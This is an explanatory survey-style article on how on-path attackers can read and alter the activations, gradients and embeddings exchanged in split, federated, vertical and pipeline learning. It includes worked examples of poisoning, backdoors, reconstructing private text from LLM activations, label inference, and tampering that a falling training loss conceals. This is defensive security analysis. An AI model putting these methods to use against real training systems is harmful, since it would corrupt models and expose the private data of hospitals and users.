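# Interception and alteration of shared representations in distributed learning

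## What machines exchange in distributed learning, and what an attacker between them can do

In distributed learning, several machines train one machine-learning model together. People use it either because different owners hold the data and cannot or will not pool them, as with hospital records or the text people type on their phones, or because the model is too big for a single machine. In both cases the machines must exchange numbers throughout training. In several common arrangements those numbers are representations, the values that a neural network computes from an input at one of its inner layers.

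Someone on the network that carries these messages may be able to read them. If the receiver cannot detect changes, that person can also alter the messages, and the model then learns from the altered numbers. What an attacker can achieve depends on which numbers the machines send, which in turn depends on how they divide the training work.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps.

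Take a network that should recognise cats. In the forward pass a photo goes in at the first layer and a prediction comes out at the last, say a 20% chance of "cat". The loss is a number for how wrong that prediction is, given the correct label. The gradient then gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would grow if that weight grew a little. In the update, each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

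new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Then the next photos come in, usually in batches of a few dozen or more.

Computing the gradient is the backward pass, since it starts at the loss and works back towards the first layer. Write x for the input, z = f(x) for the representation halfway up the network, g(z) for the prediction and L for the loss. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for the weights of the lower half, f, is

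∂L/∂z × ∂z/∂(weights of f)

The first factor comes from the upper half of the network and the label, while the second needs only the input and the lower half. So a machine that holds the lower half can train it using only ∂L/∂z from the upper half. This gradient is a list of numbers as long as z. Two machines can therefore train one network by repeatedly exchanging z for ∂L/∂z, and most of the arrangements below are versions of this exchange.

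### What each arrangement sends

| Arrangement | What a client or machine sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Weights, after training on its own data | Weights averaged over clients |
| Split learning | Activations, often with labels | Gradient for those activations |
| Split federated learning | The same, plus its part of the model from time to time | The same, plus an averaged client part |
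| Vertical federated learning | Embeddings of the features it holds | Gradient for those embeddings |
| Prototype sharing | One average representation per class | Prototypes averaged over clients |
| Pipeline training | Activations, to the machine with the next layers | Gradient, from that machine |

Federated learning is the best known of these. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name for a method that leaves the training data on people's mobile devices. A central server sends the current weights to the clients. Each client trains the whole model on its own data for a while, then sends back its new weights or just the change in them, and the server averages what it receives. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, give a version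 in which each client counts in proportion to its data. For example, if a client with 300 records arrives at 0.8 for some weight and a client with 100 records arrives at 0.4, the new global value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. No representations cross the network in federated learning, but most of the vocabulary for attacks on distributed learning comes from it.

In split learning, each client trains only the first few layers of the model, up to the cut layer, and the server trains the rest. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) proposed several forms of it in *Split learning for health*, for health institutions that want to train a model together without showing each other patient data. The client runs its records forward to the cut layer and sends the server the resulting representation z, called an activation or, in most papers on split learning, "smashed data". The server finishes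 the forward pass, computes the loss L, runs the backward pass down to the cut layer and sends back ∂L/∂z, the returned gradient. The client uses this gradient to update its own layers.

The server needs the labels to compute the loss, so in the basic form the client sends those too, which can reveal a great deal. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's labels are the input text shifted by one position, so whoever has the labels has the text. In the U-shaped form, the client holds the last layers as well as the first, so the labels stay with the client. This requires four messages per training step instead of two. The client sends activations to the server, the server sends back activations from its last layer, the client sends a gradient, and the server returns another.

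Systems with many clients also differ in the order in which the clients train. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) describes the original sequential scheme, in which clients take turns in a circle and each starts from the previous client's final weights, which must also be transmitted. Split federated learning lets clients work in parallel. Every few rounds, each client uploads its part of the model to a second server, which averages the parts and sends the result to all clients. Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways of running the main server. It can average the gradients from all clients before updating its layers, or process the clients' activations one client at a time, in random order, and update after each. In the second version, a bad batch from one client changes the server's weights before the server processes the next client's batch.

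Researchers use the names of these methods loosely. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) describes "Split FL" step by step as a plain exchange of activations and gradients, with no averaging of client models. When reading a paper, it is safer to check what the machines exchange than to rely on the method's name.

Vertical federated learning lets parties train a model together when they hold different data about the same people. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of one client with patients' medical records and another with the same patients' genetic data. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) calls the arrangement vertical split learning and gives the example of a bank and an online shop building a credit-scoring model. Each party runs its own features through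 its own small network and sends the output, an embedding, to a server. The server joins the embeddings, makes a prediction and returns to each party the gradient for its embedding. The parties must first match their records so that a given row refers to the same person in every message. An attacker can therefore change the meaning of a message by reordering its rows, without altering any of the values.

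In prototype sharing, the server sends back averaged representations instead of a gradient. Each client runs all its examples of one class, say chest X-rays with pneumonia, through its own network up to a chosen layer and averages the representations to get the class's prototype. The server averages the prototypes from different clients and sends the result back, and each client adds a term to its loss that grows with the distance between its own representations and the shared prototype. The messages are much smaller than a network's weights. Ten classes with representations of 512 numbers take 5,120 numbers, while even a modest network has millions of weights. The clients can also use networks of different designs, as long as their prototypes have the same length. But each number in a message summarizes a whole class at one client, and after averaging it influences training at every other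 client too.

Pipeline training divides a large model across several machines because of its size, rather than to protect privacy. Each machine holds some of the layers and sends its activations to the next, and gradients return along the same chain. Engineers usually split each batch into smaller pieces so that later machines do not sit idle while the first ones work. In a data centre, a single organisation normally owns all the machines, but Liu and colleagues mention a system named CLICOOPER, in which a client with data hands the training to a chain of other people's machines that it only partly trusts.

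### Reading a message and altering it

An on-path attacker is an outsider who sits on the route between two machines. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, points out that a message generally crosses several intermediate machines, each of which can read, modify or remove it. Attacks are harder from elsewhere on the internet. Richardson and Hoyland (2022) describe an attacker who can see messages and inject new ones but cannot stop the real ones, and so must get the injected messages to the recipient first.

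The older name for the on-path attacker is "man in the middle". Rescorla and Korver reserve the term for an attacker who poses as the server to the client and as the client to the server, so that the two seem to be communicating directly. Machine-learning papers use it more loosely. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean intercepting and altering traffic between participants and the server, and classifies such attacks as "channel attacks".

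An attacker may be able to read traffic without being able to alter it. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a paper on monitoring drivers with federated learning, distinguishes a passive attacker, which stores all the traffic it intercepts and tries to recover private training data from it, from an active one, which tries to replace the clients' updates before passing them on. Rescorla and Korver also list inserting a forged message, deleting a real one, and replaying an old one as ways to alter traffic. In split learning, a replay could make the server train again on last week's activations with today's labels.

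Papers on split learning use "passive" and "active" in another sense. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, call an attack active when the attacker interferes with the training, and the active attackers they name are malicious clients and compromised servers. In that literature, an "active attack" usually doesn't involve an attacker on the network between the machines.

### Secrecy is not integrity

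Rescorla and Korver divide communication security into three goals. Confidentiality means that only the intended receiver can read a message. Integrity means that a message arrives as the sender sent it, or at least that the receiver can detect any change. Authentication is proof of who sent a message, or of who is at the other end of a connection.

An attacker can alter a secret message without being able to read it. Suppose a client wants to send the number 12 to a server. The two share a secret number, 47, which they picked at random between 0 and 99 and will use only once. The client adds 47 to 12 and sends 59. (If the sum passes 99, it starts again from 0.) An attacker who sees 59 learns nothing about the original number, because any number from 0 to 99 could have produced it. But the attacker can add 30 and pass on 89. The server then subtracts 47 and gets 42, so the attacker has raised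 the client's number by exactly 30 without knowing what it was.

Replay takes even less effort. Rescorla and Korver observe that someone who captures an encrypted order for shares can send it again without being able to read it, and the purchase may go through twice.

Integrity is also of little use without authentication, because a message can arrive intact and still come from the attacker. Authentication can work in only one direction. Rescorla and Korver compare this to a phone call without caller ID, where the caller knows roughly whom they have reached but the person who answers doesn't know who is calling. Similarly, a client may be able to verify its server while the server cannot identify who is sending it activations. Mutual TLS closes this gap by requiring both sides of an encrypted connection to prove their identity.

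### Poisoning: general damage and backdoors

Poisoning means changing what a model learns by altering the data or messages used in its training. Surveys of federated learning usually split it into data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with training examples, and model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the weights or updates sent to the server. An altered representation falls between the two because it is a message that also serves as the training example for the layers above the cut, which receive no other input. Khan and Michalas make a related point about dishonest clients, noting that a server without access to the raw data has difficulty detecting that the activations it receives are wrong.

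Some attackers want untargeted damage, which makes the model worse overall or stops it from learning at all. Others want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the classic method, the attacker puts a small patch on some of the training images and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace this method to a 2017 attack named BadNets. The model learns to connect the patch with that class but behaves normally on images without the patch.

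In a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev and colleagues note that untargeted damage usually shows up in ordinary measures such as accuracy, because performance drops a lot. A successful backdoor may leave accuracy unchanged, so researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Poisoning can also be targeted without a trigger, making the model wrong about a few particular inputs.

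In the NIST taxonomy, "integrity" applies to the model, whereas in network security it applies to messages. NIST classifies an attack as an integrity violation if it makes the model give wrong answers on selected inputs, and as an availability violation if the damage is untargeted. An on-path attacker who ruins a model's accuracy by rewriting activations therefore violates the integrity of the messages and, in NIST's terms, the availability of the model.

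### Who the attacker is

Liang and colleagues write that someone can poison a federated model from the client side, the server side or the communication channel, and that the client side is the most common. P V and colleagues give nearly the same list, with participants, servers and external parties, and attribute the interception of communication to external parties.

A dishonest client has real training data and its own copy of whatever part of the model runs on clients. It is a legitimate participant, but it can send only its own messages. A dishonest server receives every client's messages and decides what each client gets back. An on-path attacker has no training data and is not a participant, yet it may control both directions of an honest client's traffic, and any harm will seem to come from that client. How much the on-path attacker can learn by listening depends on the arrangement.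 In federated learning, the whole model crosses the network. In split learning, only representations, gradients and perhaps labels do, so the attacker may hold neither half of the model unless the clients also send their weights to each other or to an averaging server.

The literature does not always distinguish attackers who participate in training from those who intercept messages between machines. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues classify model poisoning and backdoors as insider attacks, but their survey also describes adversaries who intercept updates and change them on the way to the server. *FLAegis* (2025), a proposed defence against poisoning, lists man-in-the-middle interception among the abilities of malicious clients. Grouping these attackers makes some sense, because a harmful update has the same effect on the server's model whoever wrote it.

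But the two fields start from nearly opposite assumptions. Rescorla and Korver's model of the internet assumes that the machines at both ends are uncompromised and that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between them. In most work on poisoning, the attacker corrupts one of the machines and leaves the channel alone. A result about a dishonest client therefore applies to an on-path attacker only if that attacker could compute the same harmful values without the client's data and possibly without any part of the model.

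## Finding where messages can be read or altered

Someone protecting a distributed training system can begin by listing every message it sends, with its sender, receiver, content, size and frequency, and every machine that handles it unencrypted. The list of machines is the easiest part to get wrong, because encryption often covers only one leg of a route, and the machine at the end of that leg can read and alter the message before passing it on.

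Suppose a hospital trains an image classifier with a company's server through U-shaped split learning, in batches of 128 images. The company has put a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic over several servers, in front of the main server. The load balancer decrypts what it receives and passes it on unencrypted. After every pass through the data, a separate averaging server combines the hospital's layers with those of other hospitals. With 4,096 values per image at the first cut, 512 at the second, and 4 bytes per value, the list looks like this:

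| Message | Content | Size | Frequency | Handled unencrypted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to main server | Activations from the first cut | 2 MiB | Every step | Hospital, load balancer, company network, main server |
| Main server to hospital | Activations from the second cut | 256 KiB | Every step | The same machines |
| Hospital to main server | Gradient for the second cut | 256 KiB | Every step | The same machines |
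| Main server to hospital | Returned gradient for the first cut | 2 MiB | Every step | The same machines |
| Hospital to averaging server | Weights of the hospital's layers | About 0.6 MB | Every pass | Hospital, averaging server |
| Averaging server to hospital | Averaged weights | About 0.6 MB | Every pass | Hospital, averaging server |

The hospital's connection is encrypted, but anyone on the company's internal network can read and change the four messages of each training step. A full list would also include messages outside the training loop, such as the initial weights, settings, identifiers used to match records, and model copies sent to storage.

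Overlooking one message can undo the protection of the rest. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, examined a system in which a data owner rents a cloud server to train the middle layers of a language model. As in other U-shaped split learning, the owner computes the loss and sends the server a gradient. To hide the real data, the owner adds noise to the activations and mixes 32 real rows with 48 decoys in each message. The system passed its original privacy test, which covered only the activations. But the loss ignores the decoys, so their gradients are exactly zero, and the server can pick out the real rows. It could do so for all 4,096 messages in each of nine training runs.

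Knowing which rows are real does not mean an attacker can read them. A further attack on the content correctly identified only about one more token in a hundred than always guessing the same token would. Limiting the size of the gradient and adding noise to it stopped the leak with little harm to the model.

The attacker here is the cloud server. The connection used TLS 1.3 encryption, so an on-path attacker would have seen only scrambled data. On an unencrypted connection, an outsider could also spot the rows of zeros, because doing so requires neither training data nor any part of the model.

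### How much data crosses the network

Representations are usually much bulkier than the data they come from. Take a language model that represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by 4,096 values of 2 bytes:

4,096 × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes = 8 KiB per token

1,024 tokens × 8 KiB = 8 MiB per sequence

The gradient is the same size, so another 8 MiB travels in the opposite direction. The text, at about four characters per token, takes only 4 KiB. With 32 sequences in a batch, each training step moves 256 MiB each way, which takes more than two seconds per direction at one gigabit per second. Ten thousand steps move almost 5 TiB in both directions combined.

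Small image models produce a lot of traffic too. In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) calculated the traffic for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the small photos of the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each photo, the client sends 4,096 values to the server and gets 4,096 back. Over 100 passes through 50,000 photos, at 4 bytes per value, this totals 152.6 GB. That total counts only one cut, and U-shaped split learning has two.

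Operators may be tempted to leave such large volumes of traffic unencrypted. Encryption adds little to the length of a message, but a processor at each end has to work through every byte. In a cluster that moves tens of gigabytes per second, this can leave expensive graphics processors waiting for data. A hospital on an ordinary internet connection has much less reason to skip encryption, because a modern processor encrypts data faster than the connection can carry it.

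### Where messages are exposed

Wireless links are the easiest to listen to. On an open network, anyone within radio range can receive the traffic, and on many older networks with a shared password, anyone who knows it can too. To alter messages, an attacker can set up an access point with the same name as the real one and wait for devices to connect through it.

Proxies and load balancers are harder to notice. They often end the client's encrypted connection and then open a new one to the server or forward the data unencrypted. Either way, the client sees a normal secure connection. Some organisations also run proxies that decrypt outgoing traffic to check it for malware, so a hospital's activations may be readable before they leave its network.

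Relays pass messages between machines that cannot reach each other directly, such as two computers behind home routers. A relay can delay or drop messages even when they are encrypted, and it can rewrite them if it decrypts them. In a cloud network, the provider's software keeps different customers' traffic apart. That separation does little to stop an intruder who already controls one of a customer's machines and can connect to the others.

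Training libraries built for trusted networks add another weak point. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, includes functions that pass data between machines. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, these are "intended for internal communication only". For performance reasons, they have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They also accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks, so anyone with access to the network can run code on the training machines. Such an attacker could replace the model outright instead of carefully altering activations. This wording is from the policy distributed with version 2.6.0. Newer versions exist, so operators should read the policy for the release they run.

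In PyTorch 2.6.0, *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp* includes an optional TLS transport for Gloo, one of the components that can carry PyTorch's messages. To use it, the operator needs a key, certificates, the right environment variables and a build that includes the transport. The default on Linux is unencrypted TCP. The TLS option covers only Gloo, but training on Nvidia GPUs usually relies on another component, NCCL.

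PyTorch's developers do not count these properties as vulnerabilities, so waiting for a patch won't help. When someone reported a flaw that let attackers run code through PyTorch's remote-call feature, the maintainers of Debian, a Linux distribution, rated it "unimportant". Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* entry describes it as a non-issue because PyTorch documents the feature for internal communication only. An operator who relies on such ratings could easily overlook the exposure.

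Other libraries make the same choice. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* states that this decision-tree library does not use TLS between machines for performance reasons, and it advises users to train on a secured network. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeats PyTorch's warnings and recommends a dedicated, isolated network with firewalls. This advice is sound for a single data centre, though one compromised machine inside the network is enough to defeat the protection. It does not work for hospitals that connect over the internet, but frameworks made for that purpose, such as Flower, NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL, have their own settings for secure connections.

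### What an eavesdropper can learn

Representations of text are often unsafe to expose, even though they look nothing like the original data. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) studies a user who fine-tunes a public language model on private text, with the layers spread over six machines. The operator of the third machine runs its layers correctly but tries to recover the text.

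The attacker runs public text through the early layers of the original public model and records the activations. It then trains a second model to reconstruct the text from them, and feeds this model the activations that arrive from the second machine during the real training. The method works because further training changes the early layers only slightly, so a given sentence produces nearly the same activations before and after.

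Dai and colleagues tested this attack on three models and four private datasets. ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap, ranged from 0.80 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. With GPT2-XL, the attack recovered 62% of the private email addresses exactly.

This attacker is a participant, but it needs only the activations and the identity of the public model, and it uses its own layers just to work out what kind of model that is. An outsider reading the connection between the second and third machines would have the same activations and could try a few popular models. Dai and colleagues did not test this, but nothing in their method seems to prevent it.

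An attacker who knows the exact weights of the early layers can recover the text perfectly in some cases. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method that rebuilds a text one token at a time from the representations at a single layer. In tests on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of every 20-token prompt. Training normally changes the weights at each step, so the method is most relevant to systems that keep the early layers fixed.

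Images are harder, at least for an outsider. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack by a server that follows the rules of split learning but tries to recover the client's data. The server has its own photos, similar to the client's. It trains a stand-in for the client's layers so that the stand-in and the server's real layers together classify these photos correctly. It also trains a decoder that turns the stand-in's representations back into photos.

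This alone fails because the stand-in learns different representations from the client's. So the server adds a network that distinguishes the two kinds of representation, and trains the stand-in to produce ones that the network misclassifies. It trains the decoder in the same way, using another network that distinguishes the decoder's images from real photos.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, 15 layers of which ran on the client. The mean squared error of the reconstructed photos was 0.021, with colour values running from 0 to 1, so a typical value was off by about 0.15. An earlier passive attack had an error of 0.057. With nine layers on the client, the new attack's error fell to 0.008. When the server had a twentieth as many photos as the client, the 15-layer error rose only to 0.030. The reconstructions were nearly as good as those from feature-space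 hijacking, in which the server sends false gradients. In U-shaped split learning, the server also inferred more than 98% of the labels.

An on-path attacker could not repeat this attack directly, because training the stand-in depends on the server's half of the model. But in basic split learning, an eavesdropper could train a substitute for that half on the client's activations and labels. How well the attack would work with that substitute is an open question.

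Gradients can give away labels with much less effort. Suppose a party's outputs go directly into the prediction as scores for three classes, and the system uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The gradient for each score is then the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is correct. If the model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the gradient is

(0.2 − 1, 0.5, 0.3) = (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3)

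and the only negative number marks the label. *LEA* (2026), a paper on attacks in vertical federated learning, describes this kind of attack as direct label inference and notes that it needs a separate gradient for each record. An outsider who can read those gradients needs nothing else.

The size of a gradient can also reveal information. *ExPLoit*, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, describes an earlier attack on models that predict whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will buy the product. Few people do, so the model gives nearly everyone a low probability, which makes the gradient much larger for the few who did buy.

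Their own attack also works when several layers lie between the embedding and the prediction. The party that holds the inputs invents a substitute for the label owner's layers and a guessed label for every record. It adjusts both until they produce the gradients the label owner sent. Extra terms in the loss keep the guessed labels in the expected proportions, push each towards a single class and favour a substitute that predicts them well. The attack recovered up to 99.53% of labels, and 94.38% on a dataset with 100 classes.

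This attacker is also a dishonest participant, but the attack uses the embeddings, the gradients returned for them, the number of classes and the class proportions, not the inputs. An eavesdropper who can read messages in both directions has the same embeddings and gradients, and would only have to know or guess the number of classes and their proportions.

Maity and Chakrabarti (2025) note in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* that most work assumes a curious server or client rather than an outsider. They analyse an eavesdropper who hears only what one client sends to the server in federated learning. The eavesdropper obtains the client's model if the client sends all its weights. If the client sends only the change in its weights, some error remains even when the eavesdropper intercepts every message, because the eavesdropper does not know the client's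 starting weights. But the server sends those starting weights to the client, so listening in both directions would remove this protection. In split federated learning, an eavesdropper who copies a client's uploaded layers can train a decoder for that client's activations directly.

Recorded messages also help an attacker who plans to alter later ones. From enough activations, the attacker can estimate the average and spread of each value and, with labels, the typical values for each class. If a value averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, changing it to 0.55 puts it 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If honest values follow a bell curve, about 13% of them are at least that far from the average, so a content check for extreme values would miss the change. The attacker could also send a recorded activation from one class with the label of another, in which case every number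 in the activation would be genuine.

### What noise and averaging protect

Many defences at the cut layer make representations harder to interpret. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) proposed a simple one in which the client adds random noise to its representations. But when Kariyappa and Qureshi added noise to gradients to hide labels, only large amounts gave much protection, and accuracy dropped significantly on several datasets.

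*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) combines noise with averaging in U-shaped split learning. Each client adds noise to its images before running them through its layers. A parameter server then averages the activations of at least three clients, and the training server works with the averages. To test whether a curious training server could still reconstruct the images, Zaland and colleagues measured the structural similarity between the reconstructions and the originals, which is 1 for identical pictures. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.949 to 0.547, while the trained model's accuracy dropped by about 2 to 2.5%.

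The defence's benefit varied a lot. With two other networks, reconstruction mostly failed even without the defence, and similarity never exceeded 0.134, so the defence could add little protection. The position of the cut mattered more than the blurring. Moving the cut one block deeper in ResNet-18, with the defence in place, reduced similarity from 0.547 to 0.035 but gave the clients more work.

An on-path attacker may see more than the training server does. The parameter server does the averaging, so an attacker who reads the connection between a client and that server gets the client's own activations before they are averaged, protected only by the noise.

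Zaland and colleagues did not study altered messages, and their method contains nothing to detect them. Averaging weakens a change to one client's activations, but an attacker can compensate by making the change larger. Adding 0.9 to one of three clients' activations moves the average by 0.3, and the false average then affects training for all three. Noise may help the attacker, because it widens the range of values that look normal.

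*LightSplit* makes the messages smaller instead. Each client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix, which can reduce 4,096 values to 128 and total traffic from 152.6 GB to 4.8 GB. Cihangiroglu and colleagues report that the model keeps more than 95% of its original accuracy, and that reconstruction attacks by a curious server become up to seven times less effective. Smaller messages also take less computation to encrypt, so there is less reason to leave them unprotected. But the server cannot detect whether an attacker has changed the 128 values in transit, so the method does not protect integrity either.

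### Evidence from working systems

All of these attacks took place in experiments that researchers set up. The attacks show what someone with access to the messages could do, but none involved an outsider altering representations on a working system.

Warnings about real systems tend to concern other parts of the infrastructure. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes an analysis in which the security firm Eclypsium warned that attackers could bias a model by tampering with the firmware, drivers and other software of the computers that run it. For example, a subtle change might make the model more likely to write code with weak security checks. This warning is about possible attacks on the computers and does not document tampering with messages between them.

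A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because without integrity protection the receiver has no direct way to detect an altered message. An operator could easily mistake the resulting loss of accuracy for the effect of bad data or an unlucky training run.

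## Working out how an altered message changes the model

An attacker who alters one activation can damage both halves of a split model, because the two machines share the backward pass. Suppose the client computes z = f(x) and sends it, and an on-path attacker adds some change d. The server receives

z′ = z + d

The server has nothing to compare z′ with, so it treats z′ as genuine. It makes a prediction from z′, computes the loss and updates its own weights with a gradient computed from z′ instead of z. Then it returns ∂L/∂z′ to the client.

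The client never receives z′. It multiplies the returned gradient by ∂z/∂(weights of f), which it computes from its true input x, so it updates its layers to correct an error that its own activation did not cause.

If an attacker adds a small change d to the activation, the returned gradient is wrong by roughly H × d, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation. H measures how fast the gradient changes as the activation changes. If the attacker also adds e to the gradient on its way back, the total error is about H × d + e.

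### A worked example

The smallest possible split model has one weight on each side. The client computes z = wx and the server predicts vz. The loss is half the squared error, ½(vz − y)², where y is the target. In this example, x = 1, w = 2, v = 1 and y = 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction is 1 × 2 = 2, which equals the target, so the loss and both gradients are zero, and neither weight changes without an attacker.

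Now the attacker flips the sign of z, and the server receives −2. The server computes:

- prediction: 1 × (−2) = −2
- error: −2 − 2 = −4
- gradient for v: error × z′ = (−4) × (−2) = 8
- new v: 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2
- returned gradient: error × old v = (−4) × 1 = −4

The client multiplies −4 by its true input, 1, and gets a new w of 2 − 0.1 × (−4) = 2.4. Nobody interferes at the next step, but the prediction is 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48 instead of 2.

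Other alterations have different effects on the two halves. Each row of this table starts again from the original weights:

| Alteration | New v (server) | New w (client) | Next clean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the sign of the activation | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Double the activation | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Replace the activation with 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Change the label from 2 to −2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
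| Change the returned gradient from 0 to −4 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the last row, only the client's half changes, because the server has already computed its own update from a genuine activation. The server's half changes one step later, when it receives an activation of 2.4 and lowers v to 0.904 because the prediction is too high. The attacker had to insert a new value because flipping or scaling a gradient of zero leaves it at zero.

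Replacing the activation with zero also leaves v unchanged, because the gradient for v is the error multiplied by the activation. In a real network, the server's layers usually also have constant terms (biases), which would still change.

In *Pigeon-SL*, Park, Quek and Seo (2025) study split learning attacks in which dishonest clients falsify labels, activations or gradients. In the gradient attack, a client distorts the gradient it has received before using it to update its own layers. An outsider who distorts the same gradient in transit causes an honest client to make the same corrupted update unknowingly.

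### One altered message or many

The toy model recovers from a single flipped activation. Its prediction is 1.37 after one clean step, 1.77 after two and 1.92 after three. The weights settle near v = 0.8 and w = 2.49, which differ from the earlier values but have the same product.

If the attacker flips every activation, the result is worse and harder to notice. After five steps, v is about −0.80 and w about 2.36. The server still receives flipped activations, so it computes predictions of 1.90 against a target of 2, and its loss is falling towards zero. But the model would output −1.90 on a clean activation. Testing the model over the same connection would not reveal the problem, because the attacker could flip the test activations too.

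An attacker who controls both directions can also flip every returned gradient. The flip then acts as an extra layer of the model. By the chain rule, both halves receive correct gradients for a model that includes this layer, so training proceeds normally, but the model fails once the attacker leaves.

These numbers show why a low training loss is poor evidence that nobody has altered the messages. They do not predict how much accuracy a real network would lose, because a real network has millions of weights and sees many different examples.

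### How far an alteration spreads

The damage from one alteration depends partly on what the system averages. A server normally averages gradients over a batch, so one altered row in a batch of 128 contributes 1/128 of the server's step. But someone who can alter one row can usually alter all of them.

In sequential split learning, the next client in the circle inherits the damage to both halves.

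Split federated learning dilutes the damage if the main server combines the clients' gradients before each update, as in the system that *MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) attacks. With a plain average over 100 clients, one client's messages make up a hundredth of the server's step. That client's own layers take the full error until the second server averages them with the other clients' layers.

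In vertical federated learning, altering one party's embedding affects the training of every party. Suppose two parties each send an embedding of 1, the server adds them with weights of 1 each, and the target is 2, so the prediction is correct. If an attacker flips the first embedding to −1, the prediction becomes 0 and the error −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the server lowers the first party's weight to 0.8 and raises the second's to 1.2, reducing the first party's influence on the prediction. It also returns a gradient of −2 to each party, even though the attacker altered only the first party's message.

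Some vertical systems add another exposed connection. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a coordinator collects the embeddings, joins them and forwards them to the party with the labels. An attacker on the connection between the coordinator and that party can alter all the embeddings at once.

Prototype sharing spreads an alteration widely but thinly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *PPFPL*, give the usual formula, in which the server takes a plain average of the clients' prototypes for each class. With ten clients, adding d to one prototype changes the average by

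d / 10

All ten clients then train towards the altered average. To move the average by the full d, the attacker must change the one prototype by 10d, which a content check is more likely to catch. The average is unweighted, so the attacker can do as much damage through a hospital with 20 X-rays as through one with 20,000.

If an attacker alters the average as the server sends it out, the change d is not divided by ten, and every client that receives the altered broadcast gets all of it. An attacker on one client's connection directly affects only that client, whose later prototypes then carry part of the error to the others. The change reaches all ten clients directly if the attacker is next to the server. The same applies to the weights that a server broadcasts in federated learning.

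Some systems have no central server, so neighbouring machines exchange weights directly. In the textbook *Federated Learning*, Jung (2026) defines model poisoning in such a network as an attack in which someone controls some of the links and replaces the weights sent over them. Jung also traces the effect of poisoned data along a chain of three machines. The first machine's update goes wrong in one round, the second's in the next and the third's in the one after. In a connected network, the error can eventually reach every machine.

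In pipeline training, an altered activation corrupts the input of every later stage, and the resulting wrong gradient passes back through every earlier stage. An altered gradient affects only the stages before the point of attack, at least in that step. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, point out that a stage usually has no comparable values to check its input against. It has no way to detect tampering even when its input is all zeros, so it processes the zeros and passes on the result.

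This also makes the source hard to find. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error can grow from stage to stage and may not be large enough to detect until several stages later. A monitoring system may then blame an honest machine. Both papers assume dishonest workers, but the receiving stage is in the same position when an outsider has altered the message.

### Altering messages after training

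Many systems stay split after training, so clients still send activations or embeddings to get a prediction. No loss or update is computed at this point, so an altered message doesn't change the weights. If an attacker flips the sign of z in the original toy model, the server answers −2 instead of 2, but the next clean request gets the right answer. The harm lasts only if somebody acts on the false answer or stores it as training data.

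*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this stage in one of the few experiments with a true on-path attacker. It assumes an outsider who can read, replay and alter messages on some of the connections between clients and server. The outsider does not know the server's model, the clients' models or the embeddings on the other connections, but can read the server's predictions because the server sends them to all clients.

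The attacker adds small random changes to an intercepted embedding and submits each version. The predictions show which changes make the desired answer more likely. The attacker then shifts the embedding toward those changes and repeats. It also tries different combinations of connections and learns which work best.

On six datasets, the attack produced the chosen answer for 38% to 99% of the records, with the server answering up to 2,000 queries about each record. Yao and colleagues justify repeated queries as a way to cope with lost transmissions, but a real system could allow far fewer, and success generally fell with a lower limit.

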